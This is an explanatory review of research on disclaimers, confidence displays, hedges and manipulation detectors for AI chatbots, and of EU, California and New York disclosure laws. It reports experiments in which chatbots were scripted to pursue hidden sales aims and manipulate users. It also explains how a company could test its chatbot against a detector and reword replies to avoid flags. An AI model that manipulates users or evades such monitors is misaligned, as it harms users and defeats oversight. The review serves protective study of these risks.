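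The drawback is clearer with the jars. With implied answers, people followed bad advice less often, but their use of good advice fell by 35 percentage points, so they followed both kinds equally often. Bo, Wan and Anderson report that this fall was not significant (p = 0.17). That may be a misprint, because when they counted any movement towards the advice as following it, a smaller fall from 91% to 67% was highly significant (p < 0.001). They suggest that some people didn't think the calculation was worth the effort.

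The results change again if only near-complete adoption of the AI's estimate counts as reliance. By that standard, highlighting reduced useful reliance from 47% to 30%, and the disclaimer reduced overreliance from 32% to 21%. Both changes were significant. People who saw highlighted words seem to have used the advice but hesitated to adopt it in full.

The one exception to the pattern was the disclaimer on the LSAT questions, where people followed more good advice and less bad advice. The study's summary measure, the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice, rose from 1.17 to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04).

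That measure can rise just because people become more cautious. In the savers example, it rises from 70 ÷ 60 = 1.17 to 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25. Caution can't explain the disclaimer's result, since people followed good advice slightly more often. But the result might be due to chance, because it was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons on this measure and came from just two questions.

If the effect is real, it may be because people can check an LSAT answer by rereading the question but can't check the number of beans in a jar from a photograph that hides many of them. A reminder to verify can help people tell good advice from bad only if they have some way to check it.

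Participants' LSAT accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it, but it would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Their confidence was a poor guide to which answer to choose, because across the groups it rose more when people used the advice badly than when they used it well.

Everyone in the experiment had to answer before seeing advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing. This gave even the ordinary group some protection, so the three designs might do more for people who ask an AI before forming their own answer.

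### Where a confidence display gets its signal

Confidence displays, such as highlighting, show users how likely an answer, or part of it, is to be right. *U-Lens* (2026), which looks at uncertainty in long AI answers, distinguishes numerical, graphical and verbal displays. An interface might put "85% confident" under a reply, shade doubtful words, or have the chatbot start with "I'm not sure, but". Because these displays vary from one answer to the next, they could help users tell right answers from wrong ones, which a general warning can't do.

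A numerical confidence score often comes from asking the model how likely its answer is to be correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) used a separate request, sent after the model had answered, that asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. The reported confidence reflected the model's commitment to its answer more than whether the answer was right.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that this fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. The paper also found that rewording the request for a confidence score, without changing its meaning, could change the score enough to move an answer across a cut-off. An interface that warned users about every answer scoring below 70 might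 therefore flag a claim under one wording of the request but not another.

Word highlighting uses the probabilities a language model assigns to each possible next small piece of text as it writes. Bo, Wan and Anderson highlighted pieces with a probability below about 37% in strong red and those between about 37% and 61% in pale pink. These probabilities partly measure how predictable the wording is. In a sentence saying that a fund fell 40%, a model might give the figure a high probability but split the verb's probability about evenly between "fell" and "dropped". The interface would then highlight the verb and leave the figure unmarked.

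A verbal hedge is part of the answer, so the model's training affects when it appears. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes it as an established finding that models tend to be overconfident and write assertively when the evidence calls for a hedge.

A confidence display is calibrated if its numbers match how often the answers are right. Suppose a saver sees "85% confident" beside 20 claims about funds. If the display is calibrated, about 17 of the claims will be true. If only 12 are true, a saver who trusts the display and accepts all 20 will accept eight false claims while expecting about three.

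Confidence scores need to be calibrated, but calibration is not enough. An AI that is right 85% of the time could put "85%" beside every claim and be perfectly calibrated, but the saver would learn nothing about which claims to doubt. The scores also have to be higher for true claims than for false ones. Even then, they would help only against errors, not against true facts chosen to mislead.

### Hedges, scores and highlights in use

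People react strongly to hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people never relied on an answer that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", but they relied on one that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. Small changes in wording also mattered. People relied on the answer 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of the time after "I'm pretty confident it's". A model that used such phrases carelessly could easily mislead people.

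Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran an early experiment on hedges in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a supposed AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of those answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw the answers without hedges. For the other two, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the answers, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but").

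| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy, while the effects of impersonal hedges were not significant. Because exactly half of the AI's answers were right, these figures also give a rough estimate of how often people followed each kind:

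right answers followed = agreement + accuracy − 50%

wrong answers followed = agreement − accuracy + 50%

First-person hedges seem to have reduced reliance on wrong answers while leaving good advice intact. Without hedges, people followed about 95% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones. With first-person hedges, they followed about 98% and 52%. These estimates are approximate because the published percentages come from a statistical model, but they match Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the gain came from reduced overreliance.

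The researchers placed the hedges at random, so people can't have used them to identify wrong answers. People probably got better at telling right answers from wrong ones by checking them. They could use any source they liked, and those who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. However, their accuracy was about the same on both kinds of answer, so the hedges may have made them more careful throughout. People without the AI did slightly better than any group that had it, so the results don't show that this AI was worth using.

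More recent work has been less encouraging. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each of 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a hedge, while others saw source icons or neither.

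High-confidence signs raised the average rating of an answer's accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. The researchers found no indication that this effect differed between right and wrong answers, so a badly calibrated display could make false answers slightly more believable. They assigned the signs without regard to correctness, so the experiment couldn't test whether a well-calibrated display would help. It also measured people's impressions of a screenshot, not whether they would have acted on the answer.

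Another problem is that people may interpret confidence scores differently, as interviews with eight AI users suggest. Some took a score like 85% to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that the answer was an 85% match to its source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked, so they wouldn't need to. For that person, even a perfectly calibrated score could increase overreliance.

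Marking uncertainty in finer detail may not help. In an experiment described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking it word by word made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting errors, perhaps because they assumed the unmarked words were correct. Marking uncertain relations within an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, so they may have relied on the markings instead of doing the checking that probably helped in the earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues.

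Explanations can make people more willing to accept AI advice whether it is right or wrong, just as warnings make them less willing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted outcomes such as whether a student would pass a class. They followed the AI's predictions more often when a neutral explanation came with them, but their accuracy didn't improve. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

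In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this research and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They were more hopeful about information that helps people decide what to check. In one experiment they cite, describing where an AI tended to fail helped people rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. In another, explanations worded to match the model's actual confidence helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This second result is some of the best support for confidence displays, but it depends on the model's confidence being informative.

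### A warning that medical students ignored

Many chatbots carry a notice like "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. After reading it, they could change their answer. Half of the students saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback.

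Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. The average weight of advice was 0.15, about half the average in earlier research on advice. With only two options, a student's weight in each case is either 0 or 1, so the average is the share of cases in which students switched.

Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning couldn't lower their trust much further. That's plausible, but the trial was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of students switch without a warning, that range corresponds to roughly 8% to 32% switching with one.

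The trial also can't show whether the warning affected good advice. The researchers deliberately designed each case to fit both diagnoses, so switching was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The warning might have made students think harder about the feedback. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

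Another trial with medical students suggests that caution may sometimes do little harm. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 novices correct AI explanations, misleading ones, or none. Misleading explanations significantly reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones didn't significantly improve it. If correct advice rarely helps, people lose little by ignoring it. But the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and the saver with credit card debt would gain a lot from one good suggestion.

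### When a warning protects a misconception

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a warning can weaken useful influence. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue as persuasively as it could for the economists' view without making up evidence.

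Before the conversation, people saw one of four screens:

- **No information:** a blank waiting screen.
- **General bias notice:** AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and people should treat them as helpful tools and not as the final word.
- **Partisan notice:** ChatGPT's training data leans towards the political party the participant opposes.
- **Stronger partisan notice:** the same text, plus facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party and a photograph of him with one of its politicians.

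The researchers measured agreement with the misconception on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no information, 0.93 among those who saw the partisan notice and 0.86 among those who saw the stronger one. The stronger notice therefore weakened the correction by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). It also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned the misconception from 34.4% to 22.1%.

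The general notice made almost no difference. This fits the results on intent disclosures, which suggest that people resist when a notice gives them a reason to suspect an aim. The notice left good advice intact, but it might also do nothing against bad advice, which is a problem for designers.

The transcripts also resemble the evidence from tests of forewarning. People who saw the stronger partisan notice wrote and argued more, rather than just disengaging. Counterarguing should protect the saver from a sales pitch, but these people were arguing against claims that most economists accept. Arguing back helps people tell good advice from bad only if their objections are better when the AI is wrong than when it's right.

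This experiment tested partisan notices, so it is only indirect evidence about safety warnings. Notices that provoke political hostility could make people reject good information in a way that a notice about sales commissions wouldn't. The facts in the partisan notices were also selective. Democrats read about Altman's donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read about his donations to Democrats. Still, a company that wanted to discredit an honest fact-checking chatbot could use true statements in the same way.

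The chatbot was also trying to persuade people, and an honest disclosure of its intent would have had to say so. Users might become suspicious even though its aim was to correct their mistakes. Stating that aim and giving users a way to check the evidence could reduce this risk, but nobody has compared such a disclosure with a plain one in these conversations.

### Why steady trust proves little

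The other main persuasion trials didn't test whether protected people would accept help from a good adviser. Every chatbot in the DISARM trial had a harmful aim. The AI Watchdog trial measured compliance only after manipulative replies, and the sycophancy banners appeared only above chatbots that sided with the user. Salvi and colleagues put their labels on books they had randomly chosen to promote. Orchinik and Rand, like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, used chatbots that argued for political positions, and it's usually unclear whether changing one's mind about those is an improvement.

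Some of these trials measured trust instead. It didn't fall significantly in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, but it did fall with DISARM's flags and the sycophancy banners. We can't tell from these ratings how the measures would have affected good advice.

Someone's general trust in AI covers many systems and many uses. The saver could rate that trust at 60 out of 100 before and after a warning, perhaps thinking of how well AI translates emails, and still become much less willing to take an AI's advice about money.

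In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the notice that weakened the chatbot's correction by 28% reduced general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, that would be a fall of 2.5 points. The confidence interval in Orchinik and Rand's experiments allowed a fall of up to 2.35 points, so a fall in trust nearly that large could have gone undetected even if the chatbot had lost a good deal of its useful influence.

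Trust can also fall without people relying less on good advice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the AI again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. Yet they seem to have followed its correct answers as often as before. A designer who looked only at trust might have rejected the hedges, even though they helped people reject bad answers.

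## Can per-turn interventions work outside experiments?

In the trials of DISARM and AI Watchdog, researchers ran both the chatbot and the protection, and each session lasted no more than about 40 minutes. To get similar help with a real chatbot, a user would need software that can detect manipulative replies and someone willing to run it, and would have to keep reading its flags after months of use. A fixed warning doesn't require the software or anyone to run it, but the user would still have to keep reading it.

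People who favour fixed warnings can argue that the modest protection these warnings give is better than stronger protection from flags that nobody can build. Those who favour flags can reply that the identity label, the easiest warning to require by law, had no measurable effect on persuasion.

### How well software detects manipulation

Smith and colleagues tried to detect manipulation from text alone before they gave up and had DISARM read the chatbot's plan. Two of them separately labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled them too. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

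kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders each mark 30 of 100 replies as manipulative. If each chose the 30 at random, they would agree on about 58 replies (9 that both marked and 49 that neither marked). If they agree on 75, kappa is (0.75 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.40, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

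The two researchers agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of 0.352 to 0.486), and the model's agreement with them was barely better than chance (0.010 to 0.106). The researchers' disagreement is a problem for anyone building a detector, because developers need reliable labels to train and test it. The labels may have been hard to agree on partly because the chatbot could use 17 tactics to pursue five types of hidden aim.

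Poonsiriwong and colleagues had more success with an easier task. They tested nine open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, on 90 replies each. The best, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, matched the script on 92% of replies. It missed 2 of the 30 manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 60. Five other models caught every manipulative reply but flagged between 11 and 54 of the 60 non-manipulative ones.

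During the AI Watchdog trial itself, the chosen model agreed with the script only about 80% of the time. Some decline from its test score was likely, because the top score among nine models on a small test is probably partly luck. Each participant received 28 replies, ten of them scripted to be manipulative. On average, the detector caught 8.7 of those ten and flagged 4.4 of the other 18, so about one alert in three was false according to the script. The chatbot may have manipulated people a few times when the script didn't call for it, but human coders found manipulation in only 2% of the replies that weren't scripted to be manipulative, while the detector flagged 25% of them.

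These figures imply a kappa of about 0.59 between the detector and the script, far higher than in DISARM's pilot. But the detector had an unusual advantage, because its instructions closely matched the chatbot's. For example, the chatbot had to describe one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the other in exactly one plain sentence, and the detector had to look for several sentences about one option and one about the other. A company with a real sales target wouldn't give the detector's developers such a close description of what to look for.

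Still, the dismissible alerts reduced compliance even though about a third of them were false. A detector can evidently help people for half an hour despite making quite a few mistakes, but those mistakes matter more when manipulation is rare.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose the saver has a conversation of 20 replies, one of which is manipulative. The detector flags 80% of manipulative replies and 10% of innocent ones. On average, it will produce 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 true flags and 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 false ones:

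share of flags that are right = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1.9) ≈ 30%

A detector that is right about most replies can therefore be wrong about most of the replies it flags, because replies without undue influence far outnumber those with it. The table shows how the accuracy of the flags varies with the chatbot and the detector. The third row uses the error rates from the AI Watchdog trial.

| Manipulative replies out of 20 | Manipulative replies flagged | Innocent replies flagged | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
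|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.9 | 30% |
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 8.0 | 1.0 | 89% |
| 1 | 87% | 25% | 0.9 | 4.7 | 16% |
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 0 | 2.0 | 0% |

The last row shows an honest chatbot. If the saver talked to it twice a week, they would see about 200 flags a year, all of them false. Trials in which the chatbot manipulates people in a third or more of its replies make flags look much more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

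Counting flags over a whole conversation would help. Suppose the interface warned the user only after the detector had flagged six of the 20 replies. If the detector's errors were independent, the interface would wrongly warn about an honest chatbot in about 1% of conversations and catch a chatbot that manipulated people in half of its replies about 99% of the time. This supports a running summary like DISARM's. But the six-flag threshold would catch a chatbot with one manipulative reply in 20 only about 3% of the time, and one well-placed sentence might be enough to sell the volatile fund.

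### Warning fatigue

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Much of the evidence for this comes from computer security, where browsers and operating systems have shown people warnings for decades. Smith and colleagues cite a 2016 paper, *From Warning to Wallpaper*, on how the brain gets used to security warnings.

Changing how a warning looks can slow this decline, according to research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. In an experiment they also cite, security dialogs that briefly blocked a risky action to draw attention to the important information made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. But even warnings redesigned using the best available principles didn't stop every unsafe action.

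People are slower to recognise a warning that varies. For this reason, AI Watchdog's dog always barks in the same way, while the question that comes with the bark changes to fit the conversation. That seems a sensible compromise, though the trial was too short to show whether it slows fatigue.

Showing fewer warnings should help too, though the evidence is less direct. In *Adjust for Trust*, explanations of why an AI might be wrong worked better when they appeared only at moments of high trust than when they appeared every time.

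Fixed warnings also cause fatigue, probably more than flags do. People have no reason to look again at a banner that never changes, whereas a flag appears and disappears. Flags lose this advantage if the detector is poor. When 70% of flags are wrong, users learn that most are false alarms, which gives them a good reason besides fatigue to stop reading them.

### How people question AI answers in real conversations

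Flags are meant to get people to question what they read, so it helps to know how much they already do. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 AI answers and the messages users sent next. The conversations came from one collection of chats that people had shared publicly and another of chats that people had agreed to contribute.

In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned 28.7% of these, either by asking for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") or by disputing them. They carried on without visible objection after the rest. Some may have looked things up in another tab, which the records wouldn't show.

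This questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned at least about 71% of answers. This group included 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing. Technical answers may get more scrutiny because users find out at once when code doesn't run, whereas the saver might not learn for years that the advice was bad.

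People who had just questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next. This was mostly because people questioned answers more in some conversations than in others, not because one question led to another. A flag that gets the saver to question one reply may therefore do little to make them question later ones.

The answers also gave people little to check. Biswas and Lin's software found appeals to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. In a small check, the software was right about two-thirds of the time, which would lower the first figure to about 21%. Appeals to authority would then still be about 16 times as common as web addresses.

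Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" doesn't help if it has a sales target, because the answer comes from the same system that made the claim. A useful flag might instead link to the fund's official record. DISARM didn't include such links, and only 1.1% of the messages from people in its flagged group asked the chatbot for sources or proof.

These figures don't measure how often people notice manipulation, because Biswas and Lin didn't check whether the answers were manipulative or whether the users' objections were correct. Another AI model did the sorting, although a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "questioning" labels.

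### Who would run the detector

The company that provides the chatbot could detect manipulation most easily. It can read the chatbot's hidden instructions, so it wouldn't have to infer the chatbot's aim from its wording. It also already holds the conversation, so checking it wouldn't expose the user's words to anyone new. But a company that earns a commission on the volatile fund has no reason to flag its chatbot's attempts to sell it.

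The incentives may be better when two companies are involved. If a fund seller builds its chatbot on another company's model, the model's developer could check the seller's instructions. The developer might care more about its own reputation than about the seller's commissions, though it would still be checking a customer that pays it.

An independent organisation that made a browser extension wouldn't share the seller's incentives. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed AI Watchdog with this in mind, though they tested it on their own website. An extension would have access only to the text on the page, which makes detection harder, and it wouldn't cover conversations in a phone app.

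The extension would also have to read everything the saver typed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. If the extension sent those conversations to its maker's servers, a second company would have access to them.

The maker could also learn which users to target. In the AI Watchdog trial, people who trusted AI more tended to go along with the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.22) and to report less manipulation (−0.33). Both correlations are modest, and people rated their trust only after the conversation, but a company that watched millions of chats could learn much more about who is easy to steer.

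For these reasons, Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that the detector must run on the user's own device. Their prototype instead used a model on the researchers' server. That model has 70 billion parameters and would need about 35 gigabytes of memory even when heavily compressed, which is more than most laptops have. Smaller models keep improving, so this obstacle will probably shrink.

A monitoring program on the saver's device would still have some power over them, because it would comment on every reply as they read it. A dishonest monitor could flag good advice from a rival company and ignore bad advice from a sponsor. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore want independent audits of the monitor as well as the chatbot.

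Any detector that works from text can also be evaded. A company could test its chatbot against the detector and change whatever wording triggered a flag. This is easiest when the detector is public, but a secret detector is harder for outsiders to audit. Regular updates to the detector would help. Checking the chatbot's instructions as well as its wording would also help, but only the provider or an inspector with legal powers could check the instructions.

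A fixed general warning avoids most of these problems because it can be shown without reading the conversation or relying on a detector that could be evaded. An intent disclosure still depends on the operator being honest, so in practice a law would probably have to require it.

### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York all require some chatbots to disclose that they are AI. California's and New York's rules cover only companion chatbots, which offer users something like a friendship or relationship, so those rules probably wouldn't cover the saver's investment chatbot.

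| Law | First notice | Repeated notice | What the notice must convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | By the first interaction, unless it's obvious that the user is dealing with an AI | Not in the Act, but official guidance expects reminders in riskier settings | That the user is dealing with an AI |
| California, SB 243 | When a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, and for all known minors | At least every three hours, for known minors | That the chatbot is artificial; the repeated notice also tells minors to take a break |
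| New York, General Business Law § 1702 | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day | At least every three hours, for all users | That the user is not communicating with a human |

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets Article 50. The Commission advises that one prominent notice will usually be enough and warns that too many could lead to "banner blindness". But it expects periodic reminders where the risk of misleading people is higher, such as in financial advice. In the EU, the saver might therefore see several notices, all about the chatbot being an AI.

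The guidelines also contain something close to a per-turn rule. A chatbot must identify itself whenever a user asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests that the user may be confused about whether it is human. Providers therefore already have to design systems that respond to what users write, although this confusion is much easier to detect than manipulation.

New York's rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), is one sentence long. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out that the law doesn't define when one interaction ends and another begins. It is therefore unclear whether someone who talks to a companion for two and a half hours, has dinner and returns for another two hours is due a second notice that day.

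California's SB 243 requires reminders every three hours, but only for users the operator knows are minors (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). An earlier version would have required them for all users, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

Fines under the EU rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to the law firm Manatt (*New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*), but users can't sue under the law themselves.

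None of these three rules requires an operator to disclose what its chatbot is meant to achieve. The Commission's guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, comes closest. Under that guidance, an agent should disclose whom it is acting for, but not what that person or company wants. An agent selling the volatile fund would have to name the fund company but could leave out the commission.

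Other laws may fill part of this gap. According to the guidelines, EU consumer law separately bans misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising as a different model. It requires political adverts to name their sponsor and, when they use personal data to target people, to explain how. It doesn't cover chatbots, but it shows that lawmakers can require more than a label identifying what produced a message.

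One stated purpose of Article 50(1) is to help people avoid overreliance and decide how much to trust a chatbot. The trial of identity labels suggests that the required notice will do little to help people who already know they are talking to an AI. It may be more useful on a phone call with a realistic artificial voice, where people can't easily tell that it's an AI.

### When reminders might do harm

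Reminders every three hours mainly address emotional attachment. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York lawmaker Alex Bores argues that people can know a companion is an AI and still start treating it like a person. He thinks a reminder interrupts their growing attachment.

The argument against these reminders is that they could hurt the people who are most attached. Someone who confides in an AI companion because they have nobody else to talk to usually knows it isn't human, so the reminder gives them no new information. It may instead remind them that they are alone, perhaps just after they have described something painful. They could feel rejected or ashamed, and if they leave the conversation, they may have no one else to turn to.

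The two sides disagree most about users in distress. The Commission's guidelines call for more reminders when users are emotionally distressed or at risk of dependency, while the opposing view is that reminders to these users need careful timing and wording. The trials of identity labels can't settle this, because they measured persuasion in short conversations with unfamiliar chatbots. A useful trial would follow lonely users for several weeks and measure their distress and their contact with other people, as well as the time they spent with the companion.

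Until someone runs that trial, designers could reduce the risk by putting the reminder at the start of a session, when the user is less likely to be disclosing something painful. New York's law would still require another reminder after three hours, but it doesn't prevent operators from adding a kind sentence and a way to reach a person.
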